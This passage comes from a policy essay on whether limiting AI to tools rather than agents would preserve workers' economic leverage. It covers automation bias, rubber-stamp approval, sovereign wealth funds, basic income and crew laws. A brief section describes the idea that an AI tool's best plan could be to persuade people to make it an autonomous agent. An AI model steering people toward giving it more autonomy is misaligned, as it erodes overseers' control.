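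Even in the United States, tax revenue from AI companies would depend partly on foreign customers and suppliers. Other governments could restrict sales of chipmaking machines or tax American AI services, which would give them leverage over Washington. American citizens would share in this leverage only if their interests matched those of the foreign governments. But Americans would have some protection that people in oil states often lack. National oil companies let rulers hide how much money came in and who received it, whereas an elected legislature sets US corporate taxes and can see how much they raise.

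The comparison with oil may be too optimistic in one respect. Oil gives a government another source of income without replacing its citizens' work, so the government can tax them again when the oil runs out. AI tools could provide the income and also do much of the citizens' work. And since AI doesn't run out, a government that relied on it might never face the loss of revenue that came before reform in many oil-producing countries.

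## Whether AI limited to tools would stay that way

A ban on AI agents can protect people's leverage only while it holds. If the insurer's software starts paying routine claims by itself, the adjusters who used to approve those payments have no work left to withhold. Companies would have a strong motive to let this happen, since the economy in Sytsma's model grows about three percentage points a year faster with agents than with tools. They might not have to break the law, because a system can count as a tool even when people do very little of the work.

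### The slowest step

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern gives an economic reason to expect people to turn tools into agents. As software gets faster, removing the person who checks its work speeds up the job more. This follows from Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take most of the time. Suppose software needs 60 minutes for a job and a person needs six more to check the result. Removing the person makes the job 10 percent faster. If the software becomes ten times as fast, removing the person doubles the speed, and if it becomes 100 times as fast, removing the person makes the job 11 times as fast.

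Gwern thinks companies may therefore replace people even with an AI that is worse in other respects. One of his examples is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. In the 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including mistakes as trivial as a misplaced click.

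AI companies now have a similar bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code. This gives the company a reason to rely on fewer reviewers.

Gwern also argues that agents become more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point, which is somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If it tests temperatures at random, it will need roughly 1,000 tests or more. If it can choose each temperature after seeing the last result, it can halve the range every time and finish in ten tests. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games, which brought it to professional level. It became better than any human only after playing against itself.

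This objection is weaker against the kind of ban Aguirre wants. Much of the agency Gwern describes occurs during training or inside a computation, such as when a program selects the next example to study. A ban on unsupervised action in the world could allow all of that, and the finished system could still wait for instructions. AlphaGo learned by acting, yet Aguirre counts it as a fairly safe tool. The objection is stronger for systems that can learn only by acting in the world, as might be true of one learning to run a warehouse.

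A tool's own advice might also lead people to give it more autonomy. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a good plan uses all available resources, including the AI itself. For many goals, the best plan a tool could find would be for people to turn it into an agent with that goal, or to consult it constantly and always follow its advice. One commenter replied that a tool with a limited task would have no reason to propose this. Another asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

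### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people don't need general agents, because they could get the benefits of extremely capable AI from many separate services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. If someone wanted to design a machine, for example, one service would turn a conversation into a specification, another would generate designs, and others would simulate and score them. A single agent would have to do all these jobs too, so Drexler sees little to gain from combining them in one system.

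Drexler also argues that human oversight does more than cause delay. A design is meant to give people what they want, so asking them is part of the work. He accepts that competition will push people to let AI control tactical actions, such as launching defensive missiles or trading shares, where speed can be decisive. But strategic decisions are usually less urgent, and an AI that could make an excellent decision could instead offer several excellent options, from which a leader in a hurry could choose in moments. He therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority without falling behind their rivals.

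Drexler's proposal, in which leaders choose among options from AI services, is a good reply to the claim that competition must remove people entirely, but it would protect senior decision makers much better than everyone else. He expects AI to automate human tasks gradually and perhaps completely, and leaders do not need a large staff to pick from a list of options. Some of the AI services he describes would also act on their own within set limits, so a strict ban on agents would prohibit them.

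Drexler acknowledges that people with such services could easily build general agents. He argues that they would have little reason to, but AI companies have since put much effort into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says this is because users want agents and investors are excited about them. It adds that longer tasks require an AI to take more initiative.

### Making autonomy expensive

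Aguirre would use liability law to steer companies toward tools, rather than rely on them to prefer tools. In Keep The Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he proposes strict liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, so anyone who built or operated one would have to pay for the harm it caused even if they had not been careless. An appendix to the essay adds personal liability for executives in cases of gross negligence. Companies could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could control it well enough.

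He also proposes limits on computing power, starting at 10^27 operations in total for any model's output and 10^20 operations per second while it runs. Chips could enforce these limits through built-in security features, for instance by requiring a new license after a certain amount of use.

These measures could make AGI much less attractive to build, but they would do less to protect jobs. A program that only handles insurance claims is narrow, so the insurer could let it run by itself and still face only ordinary liability. The computing limits restrict how capable a system can be, but a system below those limits could still act without approval.

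Aguirre admits that the limits will be harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and that better algorithms may make them less relevant. If the price of computing halved every two years, a computation that costs $1 billion today would cost about $31 million in ten years, and far more companies could afford to break the limits.

Companies may also shift their efforts to whatever the rules still allow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the effects of the company's temporary restriction on work on its most capable model, Astra, in August 2026. In the following week, a set of training projects used 59 percent less computing power for models of that class, but increased use for other models made up for about 85 percent of the drop. This is only weak evidence of how an industry would respond to a law, because it shows one company responding to its own temporary rule.

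### One click for 250 payments

Suppose the law requires a person to approve every insurance payment. The insurer's software could sort the day's 10,000 claims into 40 batches of 250 and show a summary of each batch with a button to approve it. An adjuster who spends 12 minutes on each batch, or less than three seconds per claim, can approve them all in an eight-hour day. A person would still approve every payment, but the insurer would employ one adjuster instead of the 1,000 it had before.

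People can also check a tool's work less often. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can ask for permission before each action or approve its actions automatically. According to Anthropic figures reposted by CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, new users choose full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Among the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that people's habits were changing as well as the technology. Experienced users also interrupted more often, so they were still paying attention. But they had moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which makes it easier to run several sessions at once.

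An insurer could also build something much like an agent out of tools. One program reads a claim, another estimates the damage, a third checks for fraud, and a fourth pays any amount below a limit set by a manager. Each does one bounded task, but together they can clear a backlog of claims without anyone approving each payment. Aguirre favors composite systems of this general kind if people can monitor and understand them. Whether a ban on agents covered the insurer's system would depend on whether the ban applied to each program or to the whole chain, and on whether setting the limit counted as deciding every payment below it.

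### How often people accept wrong advice

Human approval means little if people approve whatever the machine suggests. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes earlier research finding that it is especially strong when people have a lot to attend to. Language models might make it worse, because their fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible.

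Recent experiments have found less automation bias than one might fear. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0 percent of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9 percent. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumor cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their answer. In 560 assessments, they gave up a correct judgment after wrong advice 38 times, about 7 percent of the total, and corrected a wrong judgment after correct advice 29 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the errors larger. Because the total includes assessments in which the AI was right, the experts must have given in to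 more than 7 percent of the wrong advice they saw.

People seem to be more careful when they know the work and care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker or absent where experts did something close to their real job.

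The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A claims adjuster who approves 250 payments at a time may behave the same way, because she can approve a batch with one click but has to open a file to reject a claim.

The same report cites a study of people who wrote with the help of a chatbot. The opinions they expressed in their texts, and the opinions they held themselves, moved toward those the model suggested. A manager who discusses every decision with a language model might therefore remain formally in charge while the model influences what the manager wants.

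Careful reviewers may lose their jobs for a different reason. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 percent of the software's mistakes but also overturns 2 percent of its correct decisions. The table shows what happens to 1,000 decisions as the software improves:

| Software's mistakes | Mistakes the reviewer catches | Correct decisions the reviewer spoils | Mistakes left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
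| 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| 30 | 18 | 19 | 31 |
| 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

The reviewer prevents many mistakes when the software is poor but more than doubles their number when it is good, as happened with the chess players. A reviewer who notices this may start to approve everything, which prevents the extra mistakes but makes the review pointless. If the law still requires a signature, the company will want the cheapest person who can legally provide it.

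### Who leads the research at AI companies

AI companies' own research shows how hard it has become to tell a tool from an agent. Anthropic rated Claude as "leading" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, though people supervised this work.

OpenAI reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organization did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work, which is about three quarters of all the hours worked. But a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

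Most of this work is agentic by the usual definition, because the systems take many steps without human approval. But a company could plausibly claim to meet Aguirre's requirement that people make the important decisions, and the test in the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* would be even easier to pass.

Both companies measured their own work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with unclear results. OpenAI's figures also don't show whether each intervention was necessary. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticized the sample size and framing of a survey in an earlier Anthropic report on automated research, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. That survey was separate from the August ratings, but the criticism is a reason to have outsiders check such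 figures.

If one intervention is enough to make a task count as supervised, the law may protect very few jobs. One person could supervise 48 tasks in an eight-hour day if each needed a single ten-minute intervention. The actual ratio at OpenAI is far lower, partly because researchers also have to choose tasks and interpret the results. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions with less human input.

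### A ban on autonomy or a minimum of human work

A ban on agents limits what machines may do alone, while leverage depends on how much production stops when people withdraw. The insurer could run its business in four ways that show the difference:

| | Few adjusters | Many adjusters |
|---|---|---|
| **A person approves every payment** | One adjuster approves batches of 250 claims | 500 adjusters each read 20 files a day |
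| **Software pays some claims by itself** | Five adjusters check only the claims that the software flags | Software pays half the claims, and 500 adjusters handle the rest from start to finish |

A ban on autonomy would prohibit both arrangements in the bottom row, including the one with 500 adjusters. Together, those 500 have far more leverage than the one adjuster whose job the ban allows, because they would be much harder to replace. To preserve leverage, a rule would have to prohibit the arrangements with few adjusters.

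Requiring the insurer to employ 500 adjusters would not be enough, because if it could pay claims without them, it would lose nothing when they went on strike. The rule would have to make payments depend on their work, perhaps by banning payments without an adjuster's approval and limiting each adjuster to 20 approvals a day. Even then, a tool that guided newcomers through the files might let the insurer replace all 500 before a strike did much damage. So the rule might also need to require training or a license, as some rules requiring human crews do.

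Such a rule would be expensive. If an insurer handles 2.5 million claims a year and pays each adjuster $60,000, 500 adjusters cost $12 per claim, while one adjuster who approves claims in batches costs about two cents. An insurer might obey a ban for decades if one person's clicks could satisfy it, because complying would cost so little. At $12 per claim, it would have a reason to lobby for a higher limit on approvals, move the work to a country without the rule, or pressure its adjusters to sign files they had not read.

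## Whether ownership and law can replace being needed

Any arrangement that protects people after their labor has lost its value will have opponents like the insurer with its 500 adjusters. Proposals range from a basic income to laws on how many people must drive a train, and all of them can be judged by how easily an elite could cancel them once it no longer needed the people they protect.

### Alaska's dividend

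A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre writes that even a world without AGI will probably need something like it, or a grant of assets, to prevent widespread hardship. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every American $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as the federal government spends on everything except defense and interest. An ordinary law could end the payments, and whoever ended them would save trillions of dollars a year.

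Alaska shows how this can happen. Since 1982, the state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil royalties. In 2016, after low oil prices caused a large budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the dividend money, so each person got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law already reserved the money for dividends. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature had to approve the payment every year and that the governor could veto it.

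Alaskans could vote, and they cared about the fund. In a 1999 advisory referendum, 83 percent opposed spending some of its earnings on government. Walker dropped his re-election campaign in 2018, and the winner had promised to restore the full dividend. But the legislature also had to pay for schools and other services, and the state had abolished its income tax in 1980. Cutting the dividend took the same amount from everyone, while a new income tax would have taken the most from high earners. In 2025 the dividend was only $1,000, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act bill summary*.

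Alaska's Permanent Fund now holds more than $89 billion. The state's constitution prohibits spending the principal, and amending it takes two thirds of both houses of the legislature and a majority of voters. These rules protected the fund, but one governor could still halve the income Alaskans received from it.

Norway's much larger fund pays no dividends to individuals. The government invests its oil income abroad, and since 2001 it has tried to spend no more than the fund's expected return, which it now puts at 3 percent a year. The fund contributes more to the budget than oil earnings do, according to Hill and Menke's *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*. The spending limit is only a guideline, and the government exceeded it during the pandemic. The limit has survived because the main parties support it, but those parties have always needed taxpayers to help fund the government.

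Governments could offer jobs instead of cash. In a survey of 12,000 Americans cited by Dynan and colleagues, 39 percent said that if machines did nearly all paid work, they would prefer guaranteed public jobs, while 31 percent preferred a universal payment. Caring for old people and children might suit such a program, because it is useful and some of it requires little training. But a strike by carers would mostly hurt the families who relied on them, and an elite with its own carers would lose little by ending the program.

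### What a stake in AI companies would pay

Aguirre suggests that governments put part of their tax revenue from AI companies into a fund that owns shares in those companies and pays dividends to the public. Senator Bernie Sanders went further in June 2026 with a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that this would finance a first dividend of just over $1,000 per person. Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed that six large companies give the government 5 percent of their shares, worth about $800 billion.

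The table compares these proposals with the existing funds, assuming that each paid out 5 percent of its value every year:

| Fund | Total value | Value per resident | Yearly payment per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | $2.2 trillion | $390,000 | $20,000 |
| Alaska | $89 billion | $120,000 | $6,000 |
| Sanders's proposal | $7 trillion | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Altman's proposal | $800 billion | $2,300 | $120 |

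A fund that paid every American $15,000 a year on these terms would have to be about 15 times as large as the one Sanders proposes, which would already own half of each company. AI companies might grow that much if they replaced most labor, but until then a dividend could not replace a wage. Hill and Menke describe Altman's fund as a trust that the government would gradually use up, so it would end even if nobody cancelled it.

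Dynan and colleagues give several reasons why public ownership could be harder to undo than a tax. A president and a narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, but giving up shares would face larger legal and political obstacles. Companies also work hard to avoid taxes so that they can pay shareholders more, and the public would benefit from this if it owned shares. People might see dividends as their property rather than as charity.

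Much depends on who controls the shares. Under the Sanders bill, a seven-member commission would use them to block decisions that harmed the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. If an elite controlled both the presidency and Congress, it could choose the people meant to restrain it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

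The American government is already buying shares in companies, but not through a fund of this kind. Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts completed or announced stakes in 41 companies, which the administration arranged one at a time after realizing that a sovereign wealth fund would need approval from Congress. In 2025, the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel and got no board seat. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump answered "I might" when asked about doing the same with those two companies. These stakes give the president some influence over companies, but citizens get no dividend or vote from them.

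### Shares without votes

Shares can also leave their owners with little control. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it gave its seven co-founders a single share with 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). That vote elects three of the seven directors, and a trust whose members choose their own successors elects the other four. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company, but their shares carry no general vote. Even if the public bought every other share, it could not elect a director whom the founders and the trust opposed.

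Ordinary voting shares can be powerful if their owners cooperate. In 2021, the tiny investment fund Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board because much larger investors, including pension funds, voted with it. The New Republic cites this as evidence that people can use their investments to change a company. The campaign would have failed if ExxonMobil's managers had held a founders' share like Anthropic's.

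Anthropic has also proposed giving 5 percent of its stock to a "public benefit fund". The board could add another 2 percent each time the company's value rose by half, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the company had not said who would oversee the fund or receive the money. The fund could do a great deal of good, but the recipients would have no say in whether the board added more shares.

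Elon Musk responded that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public, and promised every American child one share of SpaceX, then worth about $146. *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (Cannon, 2026) proposes accounts that would give adults a stake in technology stocks. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away than a dividend, because an elite that confiscated them would weaken the property rights that protect its own shares. But people who need money may sell their shares. Russia began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many people soon sold them for very little, which helped a few buyers gain control of those companies.

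### Royalties for training data

Aguirre also favors "data dignity", under which AI companies would pay the people whose writing, pictures and feedback trained their models. People could bargain by withholding new data, but only for as long as the companies still needed it. A company that has already trained a model on someone's work would lose nothing if that person stopped working, so royalties for old data would depend entirely on the law.

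American law so far gives people little right to payment when their work is used to train AI. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully purchased books was fair use, which requires no payment. Royalties would also be small if everyone shared them, since $50 billion a year from AI companies, split equally, would give each American about $150.

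### Two people in the cab

Minimum crew laws keep workers needed by making it illegal to do the work without them. American airlines must have at least two pilots on every flight, however good the autopilot is. Since pilots also need licenses and long training, an airline can't quickly replace them during a strike. During the 2023 shortage, Delta's pilots won raises totaling 34 percent by 2026.

Train crew rules have been much less secure. The federal railroad regulator proposed a minimum crew of two in 2016, dropped the proposal in 2019 under a new president, and adopted a similar rule in 2024 under the next one. Voters may not defend such rules either. California's voters repealed the state's crew law in 1964, after railroads complained that it made them pay for workers they didn't need.

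The public mostly accepts these rules because it thinks they make travel safer, and may stop accepting them when machines improve. Large airliners used to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots. In 1981, a presidential task force concluded that two people could fly the new models safely, and the third job gradually disappeared. A rule whose real purpose was to preserve leverage would need another justification once machines were safer without people.

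The cost of such rules depends on what the workers would otherwise do. Suppose the insurer needs only one of its 500 adjusters and pays each of them $60,000. If wages reflect what people produce, the rule has these effects every year:

| What each surplus adjuster could earn elsewhere | Output the country loses | What the insurer would save by repealing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $30 million | $30 million |
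| $35,000 | $17.5 million | $30 million |
| Nothing | None | $30 million |

If nobody else would hire the adjusters, the country loses no output by keeping them at the insurer. The rule moves $30 million a year from the insurer's owners or customers to its workers. But the insurer has just as strong a motive to seek the rule's repeal as it would if the adjusters could do useful work elsewhere.

Other countries would add to the pressure. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine cite MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that states can't freely choose how to organize themselves because they have to compete with other states. A country could probably afford two pilots per plane. But if it required unnecessary crews in every factory, laboratory and army unit, it might fall so far behind its rivals that even its voters would want to abandon the rules.

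### Contracts and seats on the board

Unions can negotiate protection without a new law, as the dockworkers did in their latest contract. In 1974, New York printers let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* automate typesetting in return for lifetime jobs for about 1,800 of them. The promise outlasted the newspapers' need for printers, partly because courts enforce contracts and partly because keeping the promise cost less each time a printer retired. But it didn't help young people who might have become printers, and the union had given up its power to stop the presses. A contract that expires every few years gives even less protection, because workers have to win it again with whatever leverage they still have.

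German law gives workers a more lasting role. At companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board, but shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. At companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, workers generally elect a third. The law would protect people badly against automation. A company that cut its workforce from 3,000 to 400 would no longer have to give workers any seats, so an elite could end their representation without repealing the law.

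Board seats don't seem to give workers much bargaining power even now. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared German companies founded just before and just after a 1994 reform that ended mandatory worker board seats for some new companies. Worker representation increased investment but didn't noticeably raise wages. Board seats can still make job losses less painful. In 2024, Volkswagen, where workers hold half the seats, agreed with its union to cut more than 35,000 jobs by 2030 without forced layoffs.

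### A tool for everyone

Drago and Laine are wary of relying on institutions alone, because they think material incentives shape societies in the long run. They would rather change the incentives by building technologies that keep ordinary people economically relevant and able to displace those in power. If everybody had good AI tools, more people could earn a living by directing them, perhaps by running small companies that compete with large ones.

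Owning a tool would give people some independence. If an adjuster could earn $45,000 by handling claims on her own with it, an employer would have to offer her more than that. A tool that ran on her own computer would be safer than a subscription, which the supplier could cancel or make more expensive.

But if a million other people had the same tool, they could offer the same service, and competition would push her earnings down toward the cost of running the tool. If she went on strike, her customers would go to somebody else. If they all went on strike, a large insurer could use its own copy. Many of Britain's handloom weavers owned their looms, but their earnings collapsed in the early 19th century as more people took up weaving and power looms spread. Parliament rejected a minimum wage for them in 1808. People with AI tools would have more leverage if they also had something the tools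 couldn't copy, such as land, a license or loyal customers.

Aguirre doubts that freely available models would prevent concentration, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. He also worries that people would remove the models' safeguards. He prefers AI assistants that have a legal duty to put their users' interests first and that everyone could get from public bodies, nonprofits or certified companies. Such an assistant could help a tenant or patient deal with a large organization, but it would not make the organization need them.

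The Intelligence Curse describes how iron weapons spread power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons, and that elite dominated both the battlefield and society. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary people, and power became less concentrated because a large army with iron weapons could defeat a small one. AI tools would spread power in the same way only if many people with tools could do things that a few people with many copies of the same tools could not.

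### What pensioners can defend

Retired people provide the best evidence that citizens can protect an income without being able to strike. American pensioners have no property right to Social Security, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that Congress may change the benefits. Yet when President Reagan proposed sharp cuts for people who retired early, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to oppose them. In 1989, Congress repealed an expansion of Medicare, the health program for older people, a year after passing it, because many older people were furious about the tax that paid for it. Dynan and colleagues think both programs have unusual political protection because people believe they have earned the benefits by working.

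People who lived on AI dividends could organize too, and would have plenty of time for it. If they also held voting shares, they could oppose hostile management as well as a hostile government.

The objection is that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs. Workers pay for pensions, have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. In 1995, when the French government tried to make public employees work longer for their pensions, railway workers stopped the trains for about three weeks and the government dropped that part of its plan. Pensioners could not have done this by themselves. In a country that needed few workers, almost nobody could strike on behalf of people who lived on dividends.

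Votes can have little effect when a government needs money from people who don't depend on its voters. From 2010, Greece's creditors demanded repeated pension cuts in return for loans. In July 2015, 61 percent of voters rejected the creditors' terms in a referendum, but about a week later the government accepted a deal that included further pension savings. It could not pay its bills without the loans. An elite that controlled a country's AI companies might have similar power over a government that relied on those companies for most of its revenue, though unlike Greece's foreign creditors, the elite would have to live under that country's laws.

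Voters would therefore do better to secure these arrangements while employers and governments still need them. Alaska's voters put their fund into the constitution in November 1976, seven months before oil began to flow through the pipeline that made the state rich. Public opinion may already be favorable. *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026) reports that nearly seven in ten Americans support a mandatory transfer from AI companies.
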